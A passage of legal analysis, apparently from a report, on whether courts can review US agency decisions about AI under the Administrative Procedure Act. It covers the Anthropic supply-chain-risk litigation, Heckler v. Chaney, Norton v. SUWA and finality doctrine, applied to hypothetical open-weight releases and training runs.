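### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

A dispute that grew out of the military purchase gives an example of a useful statute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, the day after the company publicly refused to drop the remaining restrictions, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military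 contractors could not do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713, and on 9 March it sued in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California addressed section 3252 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), signed on 27 August. She accepted that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Anthropic's lawyers wrote in the company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from the other case, that it had never challenged the department's power to choose its contractors. But the designation went further than declining to buy, and Congress had set requirements for making one.

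Section 3252 defines the risk narrowly, as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacking. The Pentagon had argued in its memorandum that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto", but openly insisting on terms is not sabotage. The government also argued that the company's public hostility made sabotage more likely, but Lin found no evidence that it did.

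The statute also requires the Secretary to consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which measures he considered and why he rejected them. Hegseth asserted in his documents that no less intrusive measure would work, but he did not discuss any alternatives there or in his six identical letters to congressional committees.

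The department had also broken its own regulation, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, provided the assessment instead. He was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time.

Lin then found the decision arbitrary. The only analysis behind it was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim, and undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access a model once the military had deployed it. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin set the designation aside and also ruled for Anthropic on its free speech and due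 process claims.

The government does not seem to have invoked the discretion exception. Lin's 59-page order addresses several threshold arguments but contains no reference to section 701(a)(2), which would have been an important defence to the APA claims. The government's lawyers also argued that the chance to bring an APA claim was part of the fair process Anthropic had received, which would make little sense if the decision were unreviewable. *Pentagon Defends Anthropic Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Setty, 2026) reports that the lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that Hegseth had acted well within his statutory discretion. They were arguing that he obeyed the statute, which a court can assess, and not that courts had no power to review his decision.

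The government also raised a defence that would matter to an outsider. Eight civilian agencies, including the Department of Energy, said that dropping Claude was "internal IT housekeeping", a choice among optional models and therefore not a final agency action. Lin rejected this because the agencies had ended their dealings with Anthropic on the President's orders, with immediate consequences for the company. But she ruled for five other agencies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, because the record did not show that they had reached a final decision. An agency that quietly switched models for ordinary reasons would have a stronger argument than any of these agencies that its choice was internal housekeeping.

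### The parallel case in the D.C. Circuit

Anthropic's challenge to the designation under section 4713 went directly to the D.C. Circuit because that statute provides for review there. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The court heard argument on 19 May and ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September.

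Judge Katsas found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". According to the ruling, the department had "ample support" for the label (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fitted the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

The rulings may differ partly because the two statutes are worded differently. Section 4713 refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system, while section 3252 refers to the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" one. An American supplier is easier to describe as a person who might manipulate a system than as an adversary. The courts also differed in how much they trusted the Pentagon's judgment.

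Both decisions drew criticism. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military customer faces when its supplier keeps control over lawful uses. But he agreed with her that invoking national security should not end judicial review.

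For now, the section 4713 designation stands and Lin has set aside the one under section 3252, but neither dispute is over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November. In California, the government appealed an earlier injunction, which Lin had granted in March, to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The Ninth Circuit paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit, and the appeal was still open in October.

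Both courts examined a military decision about AI in some detail, even though the government won in one. They could do so because Congress's rules for excluding a supplier defined the risk and prescribed how to assess it. No similar statute defines when a model is too dangerous for the military to use, so the plaintiff in the military purchase case cannot simply reuse Anthropic's arguments.

### Who governs the release of Genesis-Science-1?

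Suppose the Department of Energy, rather than Arcee alone, makes the final decision to publish the weights of Genesis-Science-1, and a plaintiff believes the model could help people make biological weapons. The table applies each source of law to the department's decision.

| Source | Does it reach the release? | What a judge could check |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy Organization Act | Only through the partnership with Arcee | Whether the partnership serves a function of the department |
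| Atomic Energy Act secrecy rules | Yes, if Restricted Data went into the model | Whether the department properly declassified the data |
| National AI Initiative Act | Not directly | Whether the department reviewed its policies on AI risk |
| 2025 tax law | Only if its money helped pay for the model | Whether scientists get access |
| Defence authorization acts | Probably not, since these provisions are about the Pentagon | Probably nothing |
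| Annual appropriations | Only through an express restriction | Compliance, if the plaintiff is allowed to enforce the restriction |
| Genesis Mission order | Through its security terms for partners | Probably nothing, because of the disclaimer |
| M-25-21 | Probably not, since it is mainly about agencies' own use of AI | At most, whether the department published its plan |

Of these sources, only the secrecy rules could clearly forbid the release, and they bind Arcee as well as the department. They would be a good basis for a claim if the national laboratories had supplied weapons data by mistake, but they would not help against a biological risk. None of these sources sets a level of capability or danger above which the department may not publish a model's weights. Environmental review under NEPA is a separate possibility.

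The plaintiff's best answer to the discretion exception would be to combine the weaker sources. In the 2019 census case, the Supreme Court found law to apply in provisions that had little to do with the citizenship question. She could argue that Congress plainly regarded risk as relevant, because the National AI Initiative Act requires research on AI safety and a review of risk policies. If a judge accepted that, the department would have to give a reasoned explanation for the release, and it could lose the case if it had ignored its own scientists' warnings.

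The government would reply that these provisions regulate a research programme and contain nothing about publication. It would add that the Secretary's power to make agreements depends on what he deems appropriate. The government probably has the better argument on the text. The plaintiff's prospects depend on whether the court reads the discretion exception as narrowly as the Supreme Court did in 2019.

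### The bills before Congress

Congress could supply a standard. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals. None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

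These proposals mainly address companies and probably would not bind an agency that trains its own model unless the final text included agencies. Courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), when it held that a federal agency could not use certain procedures for challenging patents.

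The law would apply differently to Genesis-Science-1 or a more capable successor because Arcee is a private company. If the model counted as advanced, the MONITOR Act would apparently require Arcee to get approval before releasing it. That approval would be a license, which counts as agency action under the APA, and the Act would presumably specify what the regulator should consider. An outsider could then challenge the Department of Commerce's approval even if the Department of Energy's decision to work with Arcee remained unreviewable. A model that a national laboratory trained for the government and never released would not need that approval.

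## Refusals to act: Heckler v. Chaney

Courts normally presume that they can review an agency's actions. But when an agency declines to act against someone else, courts presume that they can't review the refusal, and a challenger has to show why they can. This matters most when an agency refuses a researcher's request to stop a private company's training run.

The rule comes from a case in which prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency had approved the drugs for medical purposes, but the prisoners alleged that nobody had tested them for executions. They feared that untrained staff would administer them and cause a slow and painful death. They argued that using the drugs for executions violated the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and they wanted the agency to put warnings on the labels, seize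 the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecutions.

The FDA's commissioner refused, partly because he thought the agency's jurisdiction over executions was unclear. Even if it had jurisdiction, he wrote, it had "inherent discretion" to leave such matters alone, and it generally intervened only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud. The D.C. Circuit found the refusal irrational, partly because the agency had already asserted authority over drugs used to euthanize animals. All nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse.

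### Why courts leave refusals alone

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), Justice William Rehnquist gave several reasons for presuming that the discretion exception covers a refusal to enforce. An agency cannot pursue every violation, and it is better placed than a judge to decide whether a case is strong, whether it fits the agency's priorities and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. An agency that refuses to act also usually does not use coercive power over anyone's liberty or property, which courts often step in to protect.

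Rehnquist added that when an agency acts, its action "provides a focus for judicial review", because a court can at least check whether the agency exceeded its powers. A refusal may leave a court only a short letter to review, or nothing. He also compared refusing to enforce to a prosecutor's decision not to charge someone, which courts have long left to the executive branch. He wrote that *Overton Park* was different because the Secretary of Transportation had performed "an affirmative act of approval" under a statute with clear guidelines.

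Justice Thurgood Marshall, who had written *Overton Park*, agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption. He would have let courts review refusals and defer to any honest decision about resources. He warned that under the majority's rule, a refusal would be unreviewable even if the official's stated reason was a sham or he had acted out of spite. Marshall also thought the comparison with prosecutors was poor, because prosecutors deal with past acts, while people who ask a regulator to act usually want to prevent an injury. One of his examples was an unsafe nuclear power plant, and a petition to stop a dangerous training run would be similar.

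Marshall's view did not prevail, and the presumption is hard to overcome. *Stone v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2023) was a case in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Whistleblowers had told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that financial firms were wrongly claiming a tax exemption for pools of mortgages. An IRS employee wrote that the information had merit, and the agency's evaluation did not dispute the allegations. But the IRS took no action, because checking the title to every loan would have required significant resources. Whistleblowers can receive up to 30% of what the IRS recovers, so these whistleblowers got nothing.

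Judge Adalberto Jordan held that the court could not review the decision. Even if the IRS had conclusively found that the firms were breaking the law, he wrote, it would not have had to pursue them. The whistleblowers relied on an internal memorandum that set timelines for handling claims like theirs, but it allowed exceptions and did not reflect any instruction from Congress. Similarly, an AI researcher who warned an agency that a training run was dangerous might get no review of its decision to do nothing, even if the agency's own scientists agreed with her.

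### How to rebut the presumption

A court can review a refusal if Congress has told the agency when to enforce. Rehnquist's example was *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), about a disputed union election. Under the labour statute, the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a complaint and "shall" sue if he finds probable cause to believe that someone broke the law. The Secretary declined to sue, and the Supreme Court held that a judge could review his decision.

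The drug statute merely "authorized" the FDA to investigate and did not indicate when it should seek an injunction. The prisoners argued that the statute's bans on misbranded and unapproved drugs were law to apply. Rehnquist called the bans "simply irrelevant" because they restricted drug companies and did not specify when the agency should step in. Similarly, if a future statute banned training certain AI models without safeguards, the ban would bind companies, but an outsider probably could not use it to challenge an agency's inaction unless Congress also specified when the agency must act.

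In a footnote, Rehnquist left open whether courts could review a refusal that rests solely on the agency's belief that it has no jurisdiction. This exception could help the AI researcher obtain review, because the Department of Commerce might well answer that it has no power to stop a training run. She would probably still lose the case, since no federal statute requires a licence to train a model and a court would likely agree with the department. The department could also avoid the exception by adding that it would not intervene even if it had the power. The FDA's commissioner gave both reasons, and the Supreme Court relied on his discretion without deciding whether he had jurisdiction.

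The same footnote left open the case of an agency that adopts a general policy so extreme that it amounts to "an abdication of its statutory responsibilities". Its example was *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit ordered federal officials to act against segregated schools and colleges that were still receiving federal money. The whistleblowers in *Stone* tried a version of this argument on appeal, but their complaint had not alleged any general policy. An AI researcher would have a different problem, even if an administration openly opposed regulating AI, because no statute makes an agency responsible for controlling frontier training runs and an agency cannot abdicate a responsibility that Congress never gave it.

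Justice William Brennan joined the majority on the understanding that some other refusals might be reviewable. His examples were an agency's refusal to enforce its own regulation while it is still in effect, a refusal that violates constitutional rights, and a refusal made in return for a bribe. The first example could become useful if an agency adopts a binding rule on frontier models.

### Asking for a rule instead

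A petitioner may do better to ask for a general rule than for action against one company. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), several organisations had asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency replied that it had no authority to do so, and that regulation would be unwise anyway because it would be piecemeal and might weaken the President's position in climate negotiations. The FDA had similarly told the prisoners that its authority was unclear and that it did not wish to use it, but this time the Supreme Court reviewed the agency's two reasons and rejected them.

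Justice John Paul Stevens distinguished denying a rulemaking petition from declining to enforce because denials are less frequent, depend more on law than on facts, and require a public explanation. Congress had also given Massachusetts a "procedural right to challenge the rejection of its rulemaking petition", according to the summary in U.S. Reports (2007), the official edition of the Court's decisions. Courts still review such denials very deferentially. The EPA lost because the Clean Air Act required it to set standards for pollutants it judged to endanger public health, and its policy reasons for refusing had nothing to do with that judgment.

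An AI researcher could likewise petition for a rule requiring safety tests before any very large training run. This would improve her chance of getting into court, but she would still need a statute like the Clean Air Act to win. Some courts also resist the distinction between declining to make a rule and declining to enforce one. In a footnote to *Stone*, Jordan called the line between action and inaction "blurry" and quoted a 2012 Eleventh Circuit decision that treated the choice to start a rulemaking much like the choice to enforce. A petitioner can usually sue in Washington instead, where the D.C. Circuit has long reviewed denials of rulemaking petitions.

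The APA's right to petition for a rule may not cover rules about the government's own models. The right is in section 553, so that section's exemptions for military functions and contracts apply to it. Someone who wanted the Pentagon to adopt a rule on testing the models it buys might have no right to petition for one, unless the Pentagon had waived the exemption.

### The June 2026 executive order

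President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it is about protecting government computer systems, but section 3 covers frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

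The departments also had to design a "voluntary framework" with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The government and the developer then choose those partners together.

The order imposes real duties on officials, using "shall" throughout, but these are duties to set up a process, whereas the Secretary of Labor in *Dunlop* had to sue when he found probable cause. No provision requires an agency to stop a model that does badly in testing. Testing covers only cyber capabilities, so the order would not help a researcher worried about pathogens. The access period is tied to a model's release rather than its training. The order also disclaims any legally enforceable rights and cites only the Constitution and federal law in general as authority. It therefore does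 not supply the statutory guidelines that Rehnquist required.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An analysis in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that the administration would have needed a statute to impose such a requirement lawfully anyway. But section 3(c) does not forbid agencies to use their existing powers, which section 5 expressly preserves. If Commerce refused a petition solely because it thought section 3(c) had removed its power to act, it would be making a legal mistake, and the researcher could argue that the jurisdiction exception applied.

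A White House official told reporters that the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In mid-October it was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed its coverage among the things outsiders did not know. Sources told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, also reported that open models are exempt, although the text of the order does not distinguish between open and closed models. If the reports are right, the framework would not cover Genesis-Science-1, however capable it was, and a court would have trouble finding a standard in terms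 that the framework does not clearly define.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, and in July the administration reportedly gave the company the "green light" for a broad launch. An outsider who thought the model too dangerous could point to the companies' behavior and describe that clearance as an affirmative act of approval, like the Secretary's approval of the highway in *Overton Park*. The government would answer, with support from the text of the order, that OpenAI had not needed permission, so officials had merely chosen not to object.

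### When the government did intervene

On 12 June 2026, ten days after the President signed the order, the Department of Commerce used a different power to tell Anthropic, by letter, to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The Next Web (2026) reported that a legal-technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued eleven days later and asked a judge to vacate the order.

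Rehnquist's points about coercion and focus help explain why this decision drew a suit so quickly. Commerce had used coercive power, and its letter gave critics something to examine. They would have had no comparable text if Commerce had decided not to send a letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries but covered foreign nationals from everywhere. It also questions whether letting someone send prompts to a model counts as exporting the model, since the user never receives its weights.

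The episode also shows that Commerce has a power over frontier models that a researcher could ask it to use. But export controls are poorly suited to training runs, because a company that trains a model in the United States is not necessarily exporting anything. The department could perhaps restrict foreign employees' access to the weights, which might slow the work without stopping it.

If the researcher challenged Commerce's refusal to use export controls, the court would probably not reach the presumption from *Chaney*. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions exercised under the export control statute from the APA's judicial review provisions, with limited exceptions. Those functions are also exempt from section 553, so she could not rely on its right to petition for a rule. Section 4821 could also be an obstacle for Legion LegalTech, to the extent that its suit depends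 on the APA. The company could try to argue that an order outside the export statute is not an exercise of a function under it.

### Does the presumption cover building a model?

The government is acting in the open-model project, the military purchase and the classified training run. Its lawyers could still invoke *Chaney* by arguing that its presumption against review covers decisions that coerce nobody, and that an agency coerces nobody when it builds or deploys a model.

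The claim about coercion is mostly true. The government would not be ordering anyone to do anything by publishing the weights of Genesis-Science-1 or training a model on a classified supercomputer. But if the Pentagon deployed a model to select targets, or an agency deployed one to decide who gets benefits, the government would be exercising power over particular people, even though it exercised none when it bought the model.

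The argument fails mainly because *Chaney* does not exempt every non-coercive decision from review. Rehnquist listed the absence of coercion as one of several reasons for leaving refusals alone, and he treated the approval of federal money for a highway as reviewable even though it did not order the park's defenders to do anything. The absence of coercion mattered to him because it usually means that an agency has not infringed anyone's liberty or property. But an agency that releases a dangerous model could put people's lives at risk without ordering anyone to do anything.

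If the Department of Energy publishes a model's weights, it gives people something they did not have before, so its decision is part of the cause of any harm criminals do with them. A government lawyer might reply that the criminals would cause the harm, and that the department would be no more responsible than the FDA was for the states' executions. But the FDA had not supplied the drugs to the prisons.

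*Lincoln v. Vigil* already protects the department's funding choices, so Rehnquist's point about resources adds little there. His point hardly applies to the release of a finished model, where the main question is risk.

Training or buying a model also gives a court something to examine, such as the partnership with Arcee or the Pentagon's agreements with AI companies. Even the classified training run would begin with an instruction to a laboratory, although the plaintiff might never see it. The comparison with prosecutors doesn't help the government either, because an agency that trains or buys a model is not deciding whether to enforce a law against anyone, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar comparison in *Regents*. For the military purchase and the classified training run, the government has better arguments: courts are reluctant to second-guess military judgments, and there are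 no statutory standards to apply.

*Chaney* could still affect the open-model project if the plaintiff challenges a failure to act. Suppose Arcee alone decides to publish the weights, and the plaintiff complains that the Department of Energy should have used its partnership rights to stop it. She would be asking the government to restrain a private company, as the prisoners were asking the FDA to restrain the states' prisons. A court might well apply the presumption against review. Under *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), she would also have to show that the law required the department to take a specific step. She would have a better chance if she challenged one of the department's own acts, such as clearing laboratory data for training.

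## Programmes and single decisions: Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance

A plaintiff also has to identify the specific action she is challenging. The APA allows review of "agency action", which the Supreme Court has read to mean a specific step rather than the general way an agency runs its affairs. *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) applied that reading to a claim that an agency had done too little.

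The Bureau of Land Management manages about 23 million acres in Utah, almost half the state. Congress may one day designate some of this land as wilderness, and until then the Bureau must manage that land so as not to "impair" its suitability for that designation. Off-road vehicles compact the soil, frighten animals and annoy hikers. In 1999 several environmental groups sued because the Bureau was not controlling the vehicles. They asked the court to use section 706(1) of the APA to compel the Bureau to act.

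Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, held that a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. "Failure to act" comes last in the APA's list of agency actions, and every other item is specific, so he read the phrase to mean a failure to take one of the listed actions. As an example, he cited a 1996 statute that told the Federal Communications Commission to issue certain regulations within six months. If the commission missed the deadline, a judge could order it to issue regulations but could not dictate their content.

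The duty not to impair the land failed this test. It set a mandatory goal but let the Bureau choose how to reach it. A judge who ordered the Bureau to meet the goal would then have to decide whether it had done so, and would end up supervising its daily work.

The groups also pointed to the Bureau's land-use plan for the Henry Mountains area, in which the Bureau stated that it would carry out "use supervision and monitoring" of vehicles. Scalia treated this as a statement of priorities, which the Bureau could put off if money ran short. If courts enforced every such statement, he warned, the Bureau would write vaguer plans and the public would learn less about its intentions. He left open the possibility that courts could enforce a plan that repeats an existing legal duty or contains a clear commitment. A court can also set aside a Bureau action that contradicts a land-use plan.

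The Department of Energy's descriptions of Genesis-Science-1 contain many statements of this kind. The department says, for example, that its scientists will design evaluations and that people will approve decisions about safety. A court is unlikely to order it to do either. The National AI Initiative Act requires a review of AI risk policies, which comes closer to meeting Scalia's test because it is a defined task that Congress made mandatory. A plaintiff who challenged a release for violating a binding rule on testing would be in a better position, because she would be contesting something the department had done instead of trying to make it act.

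### Attacks on a whole programme

In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), Scalia had set out the same limit for agencies that do act. The Interior Department was reviewing old restrictions on the use of federal land, and lifting some of them opened land to mining. The Federation challenged the whole "land withdrawal review program", which covered about 1,250 individual decisions.

The Court held, five to four, that there was no such agency action. The programme was only a name for the Bureau's continuing and constantly changing work. Scalia compared it to a "weapons procurement program" at the Department of Defense, which no one could challenge as a whole either. The Federation had to challenge a particular action that harmed it, and seek general improvements from the department or Congress. Scalia acknowledged that challenging actions case by case would frustrate an organisation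 like the Federation.

His comparison implies that a plaintiff could not ask a court to review the Pentagon's adoption of AI as a whole, but could try to challenge one of its agreements with a supplier or the decision to put one model on GenAI.mil. The Genesis Mission, with its hundreds of projects, is even more clearly a programme in Scalia's sense.

The rule applies even when an agency's failures have been deadly. The Pentagon must report certain convictions of service members to the database that gun dealers use for background checks. For years it failed to report many of them, and in 2017 a former airman whose conviction the Air Force had not reported killed more than two dozen people at a church in Texas. New York and two other cities asked a court to make the Pentagon fix its reporting. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and nearby states, refused in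 *City of New York v. Department of Defense* (2019) because it saw the suit as a request to supervise the Pentagon's compliance in general.

This is an awkward fit for risks that build up gradually. If each of twenty projects makes a laboratory's models slightly more dangerous, no single project may look worth stopping, and nobody can challenge the combined risk. Scalia would answer that judges are badly placed to manage that risk. But he wrote in a footnote to *Lujan* that if an agency adopts a specific order that applies across a programme, a person harmed by the order can challenge it, and the result may change the whole programme. A written Energy Department policy requiring open weights for every model in the Genesis Open Models Initiative would be a good target for such a challenge.

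### What counts as agency action

The APA defines most of the items on its list, and several of the definitions are broader than the everyday words.

| Item | Meaning in the APA, in short | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | A statement of general or particular applicability and future effect that carries out law or policy | A policy that all models in an initiative will have open weights |
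| Order | The final disposition of a matter other than rulemaking | A decision on one company's application |
| License | A permit, approval or other form of permission | Permission for Arcee to train on laboratory data |
| Sanction | A penalty, prohibition or other restriction on someone | The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic |
| Relief | A grant of money, assistance, authority or privilege | A grant of computing time to a company |

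The list also includes the equivalent of any of these, a denial of one, and a failure to act.

Licences, sanctions and relief are all things an agency does to or for somebody else. In the open-model project, the Department of Energy deals with an outside company, so a plaintiff can probably find an item that fits. The classified training run is harder to fit, because the government would be using its own computers at its own laboratory to make something for itself.

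In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, law professor Eric Johnson (2016) describes this as a gap in the law. Writing about government experiments that critics considered catastrophically dangerous, he argues that the APA provides many checks on agencies that make rules or decide cases, but has "almost nothing to say" about an agency that behaves like a private actor and endangers the public. He attributes the gap to Congress having passed the APA in 1946, before federal agencies did research on today's scale. Johnson accepts that the statute's catch-all provisions could support review of an experiment, but argues that courts find it easy to decline when the statute doesn't explicitly invite them to review one.

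Courts have reviewed much government activity that regulates nobody. *Overton Park* was about paying for a road. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court reviewed the Army Corps of Engineers' decision not to update an environmental study for a dam it was building. The Court examined the Corps's reasons before ruling in its favor. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), lower courts had restricted the Navy's training with sonar. The Supreme Court lifted those restrictions because it thought the Navy's need to train outweighed the possible harm to whales, but it did not hold that training exercises fall outside the APA.

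These cases weaken the idea that only governing counts as agency action. But in each of them, another statute required the agency to study something or make a finding before it went ahead, and the plaintiffs based their case on that duty. Few statutes impose a comparable duty on someone about to run an experiment, so the cases don't undermine Johnson's narrower point.

Some courts go further in his direction. The Army Corps dredges a shipping channel at the mouth of the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, and a nearby village accused it of breaking promises meant to protect the beaches. In *Village of Bald Head Island v. Army Corps of Engineers* (2013), the Fourth Circuit held that the village could not sue under the APA. The court said that "action" is a term of art that excludes some of what an agency does, "for example, constructing a building, operating a program, or performing a contract".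 A court could easily treat training a model the same way. To avoid that result, a plaintiff would have to challenge the decision to train the model rather than the training itself.

The Ninth Circuit has been more generous, so where a plaintiff sues may matter. She can usually sue a federal agency in the district where she lives, unless the case involves land. A Californian who objects to the classified training run would therefore have more favorable precedents than a Virginian.

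### Finality and the Guam case

Where no other statute provides for review, the action must also be final. The test for finality comes from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), in which the Fish and Wildlife Service wrote an opinion on how a federal irrigation project in Oregon would affect two endangered species of fish. The opinion recommended keeping more water in the reservoirs, which meant less for farmers. Ranchers and irrigation districts sued, and the government argued that the opinion was only advice to another agency.

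The Supreme Court set two requirements. The action must complete the agency's decision-making, so a tentative or intermediate step does not count. It must also determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences. The opinion met both requirements, because the agency running the irrigation project could lawfully harm the fish only if it followed the opinion's conditions.

A case now before the Supreme Court concerns how these conditions apply when an agency plans an activity of its own. The Air Force destroys old munitions by detonating them on the sand at Tarague Beach in Guam. Endangered green sea turtles nest on the beach, which lies above the aquifer that supplies more than 80 percent of the population with drinking water. The Air Force needs a hazardous-waste permit from Guam's environmental agency and must renew it every three years. In 2021 it applied to continue the detonations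 and to resume burning munitions in the open, which it had not done since at least 2002. A local group, Prutehi Litekyan (now Prutehi Guahan), sued because the Air Force had not first carried out an environmental review.

The trial court dismissed the case, partly because Guam's agency had not yet acted on the application. In February 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed, two to one. Judge Marsha Berzon's opinion, attached to the Office of the Solicitor General's *Application for an Extension of Time* (2025), treats the Air Force's plan for the beach as a "rule" because it was a statement about one place, with future effect, that carried out a policy. Her reading is the best answer so far to the problem of the classified training run, because a plan to train a model fits the same description.

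Berzon also found the plan final. The Air Force had decided, and the possibility that it would reconsider or that Guam would refuse the permit did not make the decision tentative. She cited an earlier case in which the Energy Department's designation of power-line corridors was final even though another agency would decide whether anyone could build there. She reasoned that the application had legal consequences because it would shape the terms of any permit, and the Air Force could not depart from those terms on its own.

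She distinguished the plan from routine work. In earlier cases the Ninth Circuit had refused to review a federal fish hatchery's periodic closing of dam gates and the Forest Service's maintenance of trails, because both merely carried out plans the agencies had already adopted. The equivalent at Tarague Beach would be a decision to detonate munitions on a particular day.

Judge Lawrence VanDyke dissented. According to the Office of the Solicitor General, he called submitting an application "a far cry from final agency action" and thought it was not agency action at all. His objection seems strongest on legal consequences, because only Guam's agency could issue the permit that would bind the Air Force, and until it did, the Air Force was free to change its plans.

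The Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to hear the case. Much of the dispute is about how to describe what the Air Force did. The Department of the Air Force's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2026) describes it as "the submission of a permit-renewal application". Prutehi Guahan's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) describes it as a decision to dispose of munitions for three years at a particular site, which the application merely reflected. The action sounds more final when described as a decision to blow up munitions on a beach than as a form sent to a regulator.

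At the argument on 7 October, the government's lawyer, Sopan Joshi, called the outcome a "moving target" until the regulators acted. He also warned of repeated lawsuits as the application changed. Howard University News Service's *From Tarague Beach to the Supreme Court* reports that Chief Justice John Roberts asked whether this meant the Air Force's action was never final and so never reviewable. Joshi replied that the application itself would never become final. Justice Sonia Sotomayor worried that a late ruling could undo years of work. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought it "completely counterintuitive" for the Air Force to finish the permit process and only then begin an environmental review. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit* describes the justices as reluctant to make the group wait for the permit. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026.

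A win for the Air Force would not necessarily protect an AI project. Joshi's argument depends on a regulator not yet having made its decision. No regulator has to approve a model that the government trains for itself, so there is no later decision to wait for once the responsible official gives the order.

But the missing regulator creates a different difficulty under the second condition in *Bennett*, which requires legal consequences. An agency that trains a model on its own computers may not change anyone's rights or duties, however dangerous the model is. The Ninth Circuit takes a "pragmatic and flexible" view of finality that includes practical effects. If the Supreme Court insists on a strictly legal effect, the classified training run could be unreviewable even though the decision to begin it was complete. The plaintiff might reply that an order to a laboratory's management contractor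 creates an obligation under its contract. That would satisfy the words of the test, although the obligation does not concern her.

### When to sue over the open-model project

Under the doctrine of ripeness, a court can decline to review a final agency decision because the challenge comes too early. In *Ohio Forestry Association v. Sierra Club* (1998), the Sierra Club challenged a Forest Service plan that allowed logging in a national forest in Ohio. The Supreme Court held that the challenge was not ripe because the Service would have to make further decisions, each open to challenge, before anyone cut down a tree. To judge ripeness, courts ask whether waiting would harm the plaintiff, whether a ruling now would interfere with the agency's further work, and whether more facts would help. The Court noted that someone who complains of a missing environmental review can sue as soon as the agency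 skips it, because that claim "can never get riper".

The table divides the open-model project into five steps. It assumes that the Department of Energy has the final word on releasing the weights.

| Step | Discrete? | Final? | Timing of a suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Not if it only describes plans | No | Too early |
| Partner agreement | Yes | Yes for the partnership; for the release, only if the agreement settles it | Right for the partnership, perhaps too early for the release |
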